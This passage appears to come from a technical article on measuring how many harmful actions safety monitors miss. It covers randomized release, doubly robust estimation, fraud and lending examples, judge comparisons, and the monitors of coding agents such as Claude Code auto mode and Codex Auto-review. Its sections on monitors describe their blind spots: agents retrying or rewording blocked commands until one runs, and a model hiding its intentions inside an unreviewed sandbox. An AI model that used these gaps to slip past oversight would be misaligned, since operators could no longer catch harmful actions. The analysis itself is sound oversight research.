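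The released actions also make it possible to estimate the effects of a looser threshold. The log alone shows only that a threshold of 0.7 would let through between 200 and 1,700 harms, because 1,500 of the blocked actions scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose 75 of the 100 released actions scored in that range and 20 of them did harm. The looser threshold would then let through about 400 additional harms, for a total of 600, and would avoid about 1,100 false alarms.

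### Adding a model's predictions

Most of the 2,000 blocks contribute nothing to the weighted estimate, although the operator has the text and score of every one. A model could use that information to predict each block's chance of harm. Adding up the predictions gives an estimate of the number of harmful blocks without releasing anything, but its accuracy depends on the model's. If the model predicts 30% for every block, the estimate is 600 instead of 800.

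The doubly robust estimator starts from the predictions and uses the released actions to correct them. With m for the predicted chance of harm, it is

harmful blocks = sum of m over all blocks + sum of (y − m) / p over the released actions

In the example, the first sum is 600. Among the 100 released actions, the 40 harmful ones each exceed the prediction by 0.7 and the 60 harmless ones each fall short of it by 0.3. These differences add up to 28 − 18 = 10, and weighting them by 20 gives 200. The estimate is 600 + 200 = 800.

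Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, worked out how this estimator behaves when the model or the release probability is wrong. They studied off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how one decision rule would perform using data recorded under another. For example, a website has data on how people responded to the ads it showed, but not on how they would have responded to other ads it could have shown.

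Suppose a bug makes the true release rate 4% while the operator still believes it is 5%:

| Estimator | Unbiased if | Average estimate (truth: 800) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | The predictions are right on average | 600 |
| Inverse weighting | The release probabilities are right | 640 |
| Doubly robust | Either of these is right | 760 |

The bias of the doubly robust estimator is the model's error times the relative error in the release rate, averaged over all cases. Here the model's predictions are 10 percentage points too low and the release rate is off by a fifth, so the estimate is too low by 2% of the 2,000 blocks, or 40.

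An operator who runs the random draw should know p exactly. Weighting is then already unbiased, and the model only helps with precision. Even the crude 30% model lowers the standard error from 123 to about 97. A model that gives every harmful block an 80% chance of harm and every harmless one 10% would lower it to about 29. But a bad model can increase the standard error. Predicting 95% for every block raises it to about 144.

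Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets, revealing for each case only whether one randomly chosen answer was correct. A simple linear model was badly biased on its own. The two estimators that used the weights were unbiased, and the doubly robust one varied less. Their analysis assumes a model trained on separate data, so an operator shouldn't train it on the released actions used to correct it.

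For a coding agent, the predictions could come from people who read the blocked commands. Suppose reviewers judge all 2,000 blocks and are right about 90% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones. They would count 840 harmful blocks when there are actually 800. Using their judgments as m and releasing 5% of the blocks removes this bias. The standard error is then about 62, half that of the weighted releases alone.

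### Blocks with no chance of release

Neither estimator works for actions that the operator never releases. Suppose the operator releases 5% of the blocked actions that score below 0.7 but none of the 500 that score higher, and 400 of those 500 are harmful. Inverse weighting counts only the other 400 harmful blocks, which score below 0.7, and estimates recall at 67%. The doubly robust estimator also uses the model's prediction for the 500. If the model predicts that 30% of them are harmful, this adds 150 harmful blocks and raises the estimate to 73%. More data would not correct either estimate, because the operator releases no high-scoring actions to check the prediction against.

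*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves this for the general case. The error of inverse weighting equals the average reward the new decision rule would earn from actions the old one never took, because the method counts that reward as zero. In the example, it counts the harm from the 500 highest-scoring blocks as zero.

The consequences are worse when an algorithm uses these estimates to choose a new rule. In one example from Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good rule earns −0.1 on average and a bad one earns −0.7. If at least 60% of the bad rule's choices are actions that the old rule never took, training can select the bad rule even with unlimited data, because the estimates treat untried actions as earning zero, the best possible reward. A developer who scores each harm as −1 and everything else as 0 would create the same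 incentive to allow commands that nobody has ever released. Their experiments confirmed the effect. Shifting rewards from a 0 to 1 scale to a −1 to 0 scale sharply reduced the accuracy of rules trained with simple inverse weighting, although the shift doesn't change which actions are best.

The researchers compare several remedies. One forbids the new rule from taking any untried action. It did poorly, perhaps because it ruled out many of the best choices. Another assumes the worst about untried actions. A third limits the share of the new rule's choices that may be untried. This limit and the doubly robust estimator did best on an image dataset and a dataset of credit-card fraud. When the researchers gave the prediction model fewer input features, the doubly robust estimator got worse, but the limit was unaffected because it doesn't use a model. For a monitor, the limit might be that the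 proposals a replacement allows from the never-released kinds make up at most 0.1% of all proposals. Out of 100,000 proposals, the estimate could then overlook at most 100 harms.

Their analysis also provides a check for gaps, meaning blocked actions that have no chance of release without the operator knowing it. If all 2,000 blocked actions had a chance of release, the weights 1/p of the released ones add up to about 2,000. If a bug or an undocumented rule prevents 500 of them from ever being released, the total averages 1,500. At a 5% release rate, the total typically varies by nearly 200 by chance, so the check detects only large gaps.

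### Long tasks

The calculations so far treat each blocked action as a separate event. But an agent's task can include many of them, and an operator may want to know how whole tasks would turn out with a laxer monitor, or with none. The operator can learn this only from tasks in which the random draw released every blocked action that would then have been allowed. If a task has five blocked actions and the monitor releases each with a probability of 5%, the chance that all five run is 0.05⁵, or one in 3.2 million. A task in which all five run therefore gets a weight of 3.2 million.

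An operator with 100,000 such tasks will almost certainly see none in which all five blocked actions ran, and will estimate that switching the monitor off does no harm. If one does occur, it determines the whole estimate. The method is still unbiased, but only on average over a vast number of hypothetical repetitions of the experiment. Sachdeva and colleagues note that the variance of methods based on such weights grows exponentially with the number of steps. Releasing half of all blocked actions would reduce the weight to 32, but would let 400 harmful actions through in the running example.

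The operator could instead make one random draw per task and release either all of the task's blocked actions or none. The weight is still 20, but 5% of tasks run without protection, and harmful actions tend to occur in the same tasks. Suppose the 2,000 blocks come from 400 tasks with five blocks each, and the 800 harmful ones are all the blocks in 160 of those tasks. The standard error of the estimated number of harmful blocks is then about 276, compared with 123 when the monitor draws separately for each action.

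A less risky option is to release one action and keep the monitor on for the rest of the task. This measures the harm from a single extra approval but misses harm that requires two, such as when one command packs a folder of passwords into an archive and another uploads it.

Separate draws also let an agent keep trying until a command gets through. At a 5% release rate, a command the agent submits 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Claude Code's limit of three refusals in a row would reduce this to 14%. Drawing once per task, or reusing the same draw for every version of a command, avoids the problem, but the operator has to decide what counts as the same command.

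### Card payments at Stripe

Stripe, which processes card payments for other businesses, used randomized release for its fraud model. Its engineers explained why in several talks. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* (2015), Michael Manapat warned that each new model would otherwise be biased towards the fraud that the old one had missed. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat* (2018), Senthil Nathan said that models trained only on unblocked payments would "forget" how to detect the fraud that the old model blocked.

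Manapat gave a longer account in a 2018 talk with the same title as his first. In it, the team trains a model at the end of 2013 on payments from January to September and tests it on payments from October, leaving out the last two months because disputes arrive late. The results look good, and Stripe starts blocking payments that score above 50 out of 100. A year later the team repeats the procedure with the same features and algorithm, and the new model does much worse, both in the test and in production.

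Manapat says fraudsters do adapt, but that this wasn't the reason for such a dramatic change. He blames the first model's effect on the data. The test itself may also account for part of the decline. By October 2014 the first model had removed the fraud that was easiest to recognize, and Cook's simulation showed that a classifier's measured accuracy can fall on such a sample even when the classifier hasn't changed. This effect wouldn't explain the poor results in production, however.

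The first remedy was to release a random 5% of the payments that scored above 50. Manapat explains the recall calculation with invented numbers:

| | Payments | Outcome known | Fraudulent, among known | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Score above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

The model catches 80,000 of an estimated 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%. For training, the team drops the payments it blocked and gives each released payment a weight of 20. In the coding-agent example, where 700 of the harmful blocks are uploads of secret keys, about 35 of those uploads would run and count as 700 in training, so the next monitor would still be trained to block them. The 60 released harmless actions would count as 1,200, which could train it to stop blocking similar actions.

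Stripe then made the release rate depend on the score. A payment that scores 51 is borderline, so its outcome is informative, while one that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud. The new rule releases many payments just above 50 and as few as one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at a score of 100. Manapat suggests thinking of this as a budget, where a risk team might permit $10,000 of deliberate fraud losses a month and the data scientists should spend it on the payments they are least certain about. For each payment, the system logs the score, the release probability, the original decision and the action it took.

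Each payment now has its own weight. In Manapat's smallest example, two payments, one of them fraudulent, scored below 50 and have a weight of 1 each. A legitimate payment that scored above 50 had a one-in-four chance of release, so its weight is 4. A fraudulent payment that scored 65 had a one-in-five chance, so its weight is 5. Of the 9 units of weight above 50, 5 are fraud, so precision is 56%. Of the 6 units of fraud, 5 are above 50, so recall is 83%. On the same four payments, a threshold of 62 would raise precision to 100% without reducing recall. The team can test any number of candidate models and thresholds on one such table, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares only the versions that are running.

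Manapat also reports two problems. Precision and recall, which the team calculated over the latest 90 days, fluctuated. When the system releases one in 10,000 of the payments that score 100, each released payment has a weight of 10,000, so both figures change sharply when it enters the 90-day window and again when it leaves. Payments also aren't independent, because a fraudster whose card is declined tries again. Manapat therefore recommends releasing or blocking whole checkout sessions.

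It is unclear whether Stripe still does this. Stripe's *How we built it*, a later article about the same product, says that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. It doesn't explain how the company measured the 0.1% rate, which requires some way of judging blocked payments. At these rates, false alarms are about as common as frauds, so even if the system caught every fraud, roughly half of its blocks would be mistakes.

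### A lender that accepted 1,967 people at random

Stripe's talks explain the method but give no results from real payments. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, provides better evidence on what random release adds. It granted loans to 1,967 applicants without scoring them. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses this sample to test reject inference, a set of methods for guessing whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Lenders have used these methods for decades, mostly without a way to check them.

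Of the randomly accepted applicants, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the normal way. Monedo usually accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If default rates were stable, these figures imply that about 16% to 27% of the people it rejected would have repaid.

The researchers trained a model with each of nine correction methods and compared it with a model that ignored rejected applicants. Only four of the nine ranked higher than that model on average across four measures of accuracy. Labeling every rejected applicant as a defaulter ranked last, reducing the area under the ROC curve from 0.798 to 0.668. Fraud teams make the same assumption when they treat every blocked payment as confirmed fraud. The researchers' own method ranked first, with an area of 0.817. It labels a rejected applicant only if a simple model is confident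 about them and they are neither too similar to the accepted applicants nor too different from them.

Without the random sample, the company could have picked the worst method. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, ran an earlier comparison with the same 1,967 loans. Labeling all rejected applicants as defaulters appeared to improve the model slightly when it was measured on accepted applicants, from 0.730 to 0.733, but on the random sample its score fell from 0.801 to 0.680. The researchers also ranked 28 variants of another method on both groups. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.0009, so performance on accepted applicants did not help in choosing a variant.

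In the 2024 study, it was easier to improve estimates of a model's performance than to improve the model itself. The study used the random sample to check several ways of estimating a model's area under the ROC curve. Estimates based on accepted applicants alone were typically off by 0.123. A method that repeatedly draws random outcomes for rejected applicants, in proportion to their old risk scores, was off by 0.011. Under the study's assumptions about loan sizes and losses, the better estimate was worth about $29 per loan when choosing how many applicants to accept, and the better model was worth about $3.

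A version of the doubly robust estimator did worse than ignoring rejected applicants. Its typical error in estimating the default rate among accepted applicants was 0.117, compared with 0.036. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting outcomes from more than 2,400 features and to the changes they had to make to the estimator because lenders never observe outcomes for rejected applicants. The result agrees with the theory, because the researchers kept the random sample for checking the results and gave the estimator only the filtered data.

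The old risk scores worked well for Monedo, but only the random sample could show that. Another company's scores might be much worse, particularly if its applicants or attackers have changed, so Monedo's result isn't evidence that other operators can rely on old scores instead of random release.

### Releasing harm on purpose

Monedo's sample included about 1,300 bad loans, some of which the lender would have made anyway. Lenders and payment companies can set aside money for such losses. If a coding agent's operator releases blocked actions, the result might be a customer's deleted database or 35 leaked keys, and the people harmed never agreed to take part. The operator would also have a record that its own monitor had flagged the command. This objection seems decisive for actions that could do severe and irreversible harm, especially since an operator can learn much of the same information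 by reading the command instead of running it. The objection is weaker for actions near the threshold that can do only minor damage. Blocking those actions also stops useful work, since 60 of the 100 released actions in the example are harmless and the user wanted them done.

One response is to limit the total harm. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, reject accepting everyone in order to learn as impractical where mistakes have serious consequences. Their method caps the share of bad outcomes among accepted cases and explores only as many cases as could all go wrong without exceeding the cap. In the running example, 200 of the 98,000 executed actions do harm, or 0.20%. If the operator sets the cap at 0.25%, it can let 45 blocked actions through. About 18 of them would do harm, and the standard error of recall would be a little under 4 percentage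 points. But the cap ignores severity, so a deleted database counts the same as a misplaced file.

Operators could release only actions that they can undo. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 blocked actions are reversible, including 300 harmful ones. Releasing a random 5% of the reversible actions would let through about 15 harmful ones, which gives the correct estimate of 300. Any number of the other 800 could be harmful, so recall could be anywhere from 60% to 85%, compared with 0% to 91% without releases. The remaining uncertainty is about the irreversible actions, which matter most. Someone also has to decide in advance which actions are reversible, and a mistake could release one that isn't.

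Lowering the release rate as the score rises, as Stripe did, still gives every blocked action a chance of release. In the example, 400 of the 1,500 blocked actions scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 are harmful, as are 400 of the 500 scoring above 0.7. Releasing 6% of the lower group and 1% of the higher group lets 28 harmful actions run instead of 40, but raises the standard error of the estimated total from 123 to 214. A uniform release rate of 3.5% would also let 28 harmful actions run, with a standard error of about 149. The sloping rate gives a more precise estimate only near the threshold, where its standard error is 79 rather than 105. It is therefore better suited to adjusting the threshold than to measuring the monitor's recall.

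In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) describe a field experiment with a South African lender that varied the release rate by risk and released none of the worst cases. Loan officers sorted rejected applicants into 787 "marginal" and 705 "egregious" ones. Software then randomly selected marginal applicants for approval, with a probability of 50% for those with better credit scores and 25% for those with worse ones. Nobody told the applicants that chance had played a part. The resulting loans appeared to be profitable, though much less so than the lender's usual ones. Applicants selected for approval were later more likely to have kept their jobs and less likely to go hungry, but they also reported more stress. Because egregious applicants had no chance of approval, the experiment provides no evidence about almost half of those rejected.

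The officers also made only 53% of the loans that the software told them to make, because bad loans could reduce their pay. Karlan and Zinman could still measure the effect of the software's instruction, since that was random. Vetoes are a bigger problem for an operator who needs the outcomes of the released actions themselves. Suppose the draw selects 100 blocked actions for release and staff veto 47, including 30 of the 40 harmful ones. With a weight of 20, the remaining 10 harmful actions count as 200, and recall appears to be 50%. Adjusting the weight for the overall veto rate raises this only to 65%, because staff vetoed harmful actions more often than harmless ones, using knowledge that the log doesn't contain.

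Running blocked actions in an isolated copy of the user's system protects the user but reveals only the harm that can happen inside the copy. For example, a command that sends a file to another company's server may fail in the copy.

Finally, people can review the blocked actions instead of executing them. Review errors matter less here than in audits of allowed actions, because harm is far more common among blocked actions. If reviewers miss 30% of the 800 harmful blocks and label 5% of the harmless ones harmful, they count 620 harmful blocks, and estimated recall is 76% instead of 80%. But nobody observes an outcome, so errors that all reviewers share stay hidden. For example, reviewers who label every alarming-looking command harmful might count 1,400 harmful blocks and estimate recall at 88%.

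An operator could reduce this risk by releasing only blocked actions that reviewers consider harmless. If reviewers call 1,200 blocked actions harmless, and 3 of 60 released at random from that group do harm, the reviewers probably overlooked about 60 harmful ones. Adding those 60 to the 800 they called harmful gives a recall of 81%. But none of the 800 are released, so this method can't show whether reviewers were right about them. If half were harmless, recall would be 70%.

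## Comparing decision-makers of different strictness

Random release requires an operator to deliberately allow some harm. The information it provides sometimes already exists, because several decision-makers handle similar cases and some are stricter than others. One judge might jail a defendant whom another would release, so the more lenient judge's records show how such defendants behave when released. *The Selective Labels Problem* develops this idea into a method called contraction and tests it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

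### Contraction

Contraction compares an algorithm with a strict judge, using the cases of a lenient one:

1. Find the judge who releases the largest share of defendants.
2. Rank the defendants this judge released by the algorithm's risk score.
3. Remove the riskiest, as if the algorithm had jailed them, until the share still free equals the strict judge's release rate.
4. Count the remaining defendants who missed court, and divide by all the defendants the lenient judge saw.
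5. Compare the result with the same figure for the strict judge.

The algorithm only jails people whom the lenient judge released, so the record contains every outcome the calculation needs. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants:

| | Released | Missed court | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 | 18% |
| Strict judge | 700 | 100 | 10% |
| Lenient judge's releases minus the algorithm's riskiest 200 | 700 | 60 | 6% |

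The strict judge jails 200 more people than the lenient judge and prevents 80 missed court dates. The algorithm also jails 200 more people than the lenient judge, but prevents 120.

This comparison is fair only if the two judges see similar defendants. New York doesn't formally assign cases at random, but who hears a case depends largely on who is working that day. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared judges within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week. Within these groups, defendants' characteristics did not, on average, vary systematically with the judge's leniency.

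The method also needs a sufficiently lenient judge with enough cases. In the example, it can't evaluate any release rate above 90%. With 100 defendants per judge instead of 1,000, the comparison would be 6 missed court dates against 10, a gap that chance could easily produce. In simulations with known outcomes, contraction can match the true failure rate closely on average, but its error grows when more judges share the same number of defendants, because the most lenient judge then has fewer cases.

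Contraction also assumes, less obviously, that the algorithm would jail everyone the lenient judge jailed. Suppose it would have released 40 of those 100 people and jailed 40 more of the people the judge released, 10 of whom missed court. The algorithm would then have between 50 and 90 missed court dates, depending on how many of the 40 people it released would have missed court. Contraction gives 60. Rambachan and colleagues make the general criticism that the method returns a single point from the range of possible answers. In this example the whole range is below the strict judge's 100, so the algorithm still does better.

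### What the New York judges' records showed

The most lenient fifth of New York's judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. If the algorithm had chosen which of the defendants released by the most lenient judges to jail, it could have cut missed court dates by 20.1% with the same increase in jailing, or by 9.9% with an increase of only 2.8 percentage points. The stricter judges could have chosen all the additional defendants they jailed from the riskiest 12%, but only a third came from that group.

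The algorithm's good results might be due to the lenient judges' skill. If those judges were unusually good at spotting dangers that the data don't record, the people they released would be safer than their records suggest, and removing a few more would give an unusually good result. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training a model only on the lenient judges' releases and using it to predict outcomes for the people stricter judges released. If the lenient judges had special skill, the model would have underestimated the risk in the stricter judges' releases, but its predictions were about right.

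Contraction evaluates an algorithm that jails additional defendants from among those whom lenient judges released. An algorithm that made every decision would also release some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from similar defendants who were released. Using these estimates, the algorithm would reduce missed court dates by 24.7% at the judges' current release rate.

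They then used the lenient judges to test how much this figure depended on the filled-in outcomes. If the most lenient group released 70% of defendants at some risk level, the researchers assumed that 70% of all defendants at that level would behave as predicted. The most pessimistic version assumed that the other 30% would all miss court. The algorithm still kept 58.3% of its gain, which reduced missed court dates by about 14%. Most of the gain came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, so their outcomes were on record.

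### Assignment as an instrument

Economists call the judge's identity an instrument, meaning something that changes the decision but is otherwise unconnected to the outcome. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, describe contraction as a heuristic and use instruments to work out what several decision-makers' records can establish. They require three conditions:

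- Judges differ in how they decide similar cases.
- The assignment of judges is unrelated to defendants' true risk or to anything relevant that the data omit.
- The judge affects the recorded outcome only through the decision to release.

These conditions alone usually give a range of possible rates. For simplicity, the example ignores the defendants' recorded features. Of the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants, 180 missed court and 100 stayed in jail, so between 18% and 28% would miss court if everyone were released. The strict judge's record gives a range of 10% to 40%. The two caseloads are alike, so the true rate must lie in both ranges, which leaves 18% to 28%.

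A third judge who disagrees about which defendants are risky can narrow the range further. Suppose this judge releases only 800 people but 230 of them miss court. This judge's range is 23% to 43%, and the rate must now be between 23% and 28%. The third judge must have released some people whom the lenient judge would have jailed, because more people missed court even though fewer were released. Rambachan and colleagues consider it particularly unlikely that judges differ only in strictness. In New York, though, no stricter group released more people than a more lenient group at any level of predicted risk.

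Getting one number requires a further assumption. Chen and colleagues show that the chance of an outcome, among people with the same recorded features, would then be

Cov(D × Y, Z) / Cov(D, Z)

Here D is 1 if a defendant is released, Y is 1 if the defendant misses court, Z identifies the judge, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With two judges, the formula reduces to additional missed court dates divided by additional releases. The lenient judge releases 200 more people than the strict one and has 80 more missed court dates, so the result is 80/200, or 40%.

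But 40% lies outside the range of 18% to 28%, so it can't be right for all defendants. It describes only the people the two judges disagree about, provided the lenient judge would release everyone the strict one would. Extending it to everyone requires assuming that hidden risk doesn't affect how much judges differ over a case. That assumption fails when judges jail the people they think most dangerous, because they agree about the safest defendants and differ over riskier ones. Chen and colleagues themselves call the conditions for an exact answer overly strong, and they also train classifiers that work with the range.

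### When every decision-maker agrees

Comparing judges cannot show how people whom every judge jails would have behaved if released. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead use agreement among experts, treating their consistent refusals as labels. In the real records of the child-maltreatment hotline, this hardly changed the model's measured accuracy, probably because few refusals were predictable with high confidence.

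Agreement between experts is hard to check when only one expert sees each case. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, infer it by training a model to predict the experts' decisions and estimating how much each expert's past decisions influenced each prediction. If the model confidently predicts a refusal and many experts influenced that prediction, they probably agree. If most of the influence comes from one or two experts, the model may have learned their personal habits. The method doesn't require cases to be randomly assigned to experts, which matters for a hotline where the night shift may get different calls.

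The final model learns from the experts where they seem to agree and from recorded outcomes elsewhere. The recorded outcome was whether the authorities removed a child from home, which misses at-risk children whom other help could protect. The final model was significantly more precise on cases that the experts considered high-risk but the recorded outcome didn't fully capture.

The 2021 paper accepts that experts can agree and still be wrong, and says that the observed data alone can't validate the assumption. It suggests checking whether the agreed decisions treat demographic groups differently, which may expose a shared bias but can't rule one out. Experts can also agree because they follow the same rule. For example, New Hampshire may deny bail to people arrested for murder, and judges who all follow that rule aren't making independent predictions.

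Some evidence favors following the typical decision. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict judges' decisions, then used it to rank defendants for release by how likely judges were to release them. This rule clearly outperformed the judges, which suggests that individual judges' departures from the norm were mostly noise. Following the norm removes that noise but keeps any mistake that most judges share.

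Shared mistakes seem more likely among AI monitors than among call workers. If three monitors each wrongly block 10% of harmless commands and their mistakes are independent, all three will block the same harmless command only 0.1% of the time. If they share a language model or training log, the figure could be close to 10%.

### Applying this to monitors

Researchers developed these methods for human decision-makers, and the uses for AI monitors below are extrapolations. The closest match to a court is a group of human reviewers who decide whether to allow actions that a monitor escalates. If the next free reviewer takes each case, assignment is close to random within a shift. An operator could take the most lenient reviewer's approvals, remove those that a new monitor scores as riskiest, and compare the harm from the rest with the harm from a stricter reviewer's approvals.

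Suppose an operator randomly sends half of all sessions to a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 and half to one with a threshold of 0.7, so that the two groups of cases are alike. In the running example, the stricter monitor blocks 2,000 of every 100,000 proposals and lets 200 harms through, while the looser one blocks 500 and lets 600 through. The total number of harmful proposals per 100,000 must then be between 600 and 1,100, so the stricter monitor's recall is between 67% and 82%. From its own log alone, its recall could be anywhere from 0% to 91%. To get this narrower range, the operator lets through 400 more harms for every 100,000 proposals that the looser monitor handles.

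Two monitors that apply different thresholds to the same score differ only in strictness, and neither has private knowledge, so comparing them avoids two of the problems with comparing judges. But both block actions that score above 0.7, so the outcomes of those actions are not observed. Between the thresholds, 400 of 1,500 actions (27%) are harmful. Applying that rate to the 500 blocked actions above 0.7 would give an estimate of about 133 harmful actions, but the example has 400.

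Monitors that differ in more than their threshold can each allow actions the other blocks, which provides outcomes the other lacks. In the earlier example of a retrained monitor, running both versions at once would show the outcomes of the 300 actions that only the new one allows, but not of the 1,700 that both block.

The agent reacts to the monitor, so two sessions that began alike no longer contain the same proposals after one monitor blocks a command that the other allows. The operator can still compare total harm per session, which measures the effect of deploying each version, including the agent's response. But it can't treat the two sets of proposals as the same, so the recall range of 67% to 82% becomes unreliable if the agent often rewords its commands. Comparing the versions also requires that harm be equally likely to be discovered under both.

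An operator who changes the threshold on a known date can estimate the effect by comparing harms before and after, provided the proposals are alike in both periods. If the operator raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 and harms rise from 200 to 600 per 100,000 proposals, the change seems to have caused 400 harms. But suppose the developer also updates the agent that day, and the new agent proposes half as many harmful actions at every score. Harms then rise only to 300, and the looser threshold appears to add 100. It actually adds 200 with the new agent and would have added 400 with the old one.

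Actions scoring below 0.5 ran both before and after the change, so the operator can use them to check whether anything besides the threshold changed. Something did, because their harms fall from 200 to 100. The operator can also count the 200 harms between 0.5 and 0.7 directly, and needs only that count to evaluate the threshold for the new agent. But estimating how often the old monitor missed harm by the old agent would require assuming that the update affected every score equally. Comparing only the days around the change makes other changes less likely but leaves fewer harms to count.

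Customers who choose a looser monitor probably differ from those who don't. They might work mostly on disposable projects, where only 10% of actions scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 do harm. An operator who assumed the same rate for everyone else would expect loosening their monitors to cause 150 more harms per 100,000 proposals, when the actual increase would be 400. If careless customers prefer looser settings, the operator could instead overestimate the harm. Comparing the groups' harm rates on actions scoring below 0.5, which both settings allow, can reveal a difference. Similar rates wouldn't prove the groups are alike, since they may differ only in their riskier actions.

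A change in the default setting gives a better comparison, because customers didn't choose when it happened. Suppose accounts opened after a certain date start with the looser threshold, and 60% of customers keep whichever default they get, while the rest choose the same setting either way. The operator would compare all accounts opened shortly before and after that date, regardless of their current settings. If the newer accounts have 240 more harms per 100,000 proposals, and customers propose about the same number of actions, the looser setting causes 240 / 0.6 = 400 harms per 100,000 proposals among customers who keep the default. The comparison doesn't measure the setting's effect on the other 40%. An agent update would also confound the comparison if the older accounts' data came from before the update.

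## What deployed monitors of coding agents report

Anthropic and OpenAI both run monitors over coding agents at large scale, and both have published figures from real work. None of the published miss rates comes from random release or from a random audit of allowed actions, so interpreting each figure requires knowing how its cases were selected.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

In Claude Code's auto mode, many of the agent's actions never reach the monitor, which is a classifier. Anthropic says that actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect through version control. Users can also write rules that always allow certain commands, but auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that allows every Python command. The classifier checks the remaining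 actions: shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the machine, and the launch of subagents, which are other agents that take over part of the work.

The classifier is a general language model with written instructions, and it works in two stages. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding, so the second stage can only lift blocks. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. The first stage had therefore caught about six in ten of the missed actions before the second stage allowed them.

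This makes the first stage itself a filter, since the model never reasons about the actions that stage clears. Anthropic could run the second stage on a random sample of those actions after the fact. This would not release any dangerous actions and would take little compute, but a model reviewing its own quick decisions may repeat its mistakes.

Auto mode has changed since Anthropic published these rates. On August 14, 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same for most of its other apps. The classifier now receives more context, such as whether a command would discard uncommitted work. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server, fall into a category that it should never approve. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to run it by hand or leave auto mode, so auto mode's log will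 have no outcomes for that category. Anthropic has not published the changed system's miss rate on real dangerous actions.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where by default it can edit the project's files and run commands but can't use the network. When it needs to do something outside, it asks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second Codex agent that answers these requests in place of the user. They illustrate its work with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

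| | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

OpenAI's reviewer receives more context than Anthropic's classifier. According to the product's documentation, *Auto-review*, it receives the agent's visible messages and the output of earlier commands, and it can look things up before deciding. The extra context could show whether a destination is private, but Anthropic withholds both the messages and the command output from its classifier, which did worse on real dangerous actions when Anthropic tried including them.

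After a denial, Codex has to find a materially safer approach or ask the user, and it must not use a workaround to reach the same result. The agent's turn ends after three denials in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews.

Any error rate for Auto-review covers only the 7% of actions it reviews. If 10 of the 720 requests were harmful and all 7 denials were correct, recall would be 70%. If 5 of the 9,280 unreviewed actions were also harmful, for example by wiping out a user's unsaved work inside the project, the sandbox and the reviewer together would have stopped 7 of 15 harmful actions, or 47%. Trębacz and colleagues say that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review never checks it. Their figures date from April, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before August 7.

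### What chose the cases

| Published figure | Cases | How they got into the data |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode misses 17% of dangerous actions | 52 actions in Anthropic's internal use | An employee refused the action, or a later check flagged it |
| Auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions | 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Ordinary use; how Anthropic labeled them is unstated |
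| Auto-review approves 99.1% of requests | Requests at OpenAI, March 2026 | The user had approved them |
| 10% of sessions include an auto mode denial | One customer's sessions since mid-May 2026 | Auto mode made the denials |

The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is based on 52 actions that agents really attempted. About nine were missed, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The set also excludes every dangerous action that nobody noticed. If there were another 52 of these and the classifier would have missed half of them, the true miss rate would be about 34%.

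The selection could also make the 17% too high. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the shared history. The employee who refuses that action knows what the request meant, so the cases that employees refused may be unusually hard to judge from the text alone, which is all the classifier has. Finding out which of these two effects is larger would require labels for a random sample of actions.

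The 0.4% false-alarm rate corresponds to about 40 blocks in 10,000 actions. If Anthropic assumed that all 10,000 were harmless, any correct blocks among the 40 were counted as false alarms, which would make the true rate lower. If a model selected the harmless actions, its mistakes could have made the figure too high or too low. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't determine what share of blocks are correct. If 10 in 10,000 actions were harmful, a classifier with these error rates would block about 8 of them and 40 harmless ones, a precision of 17%.

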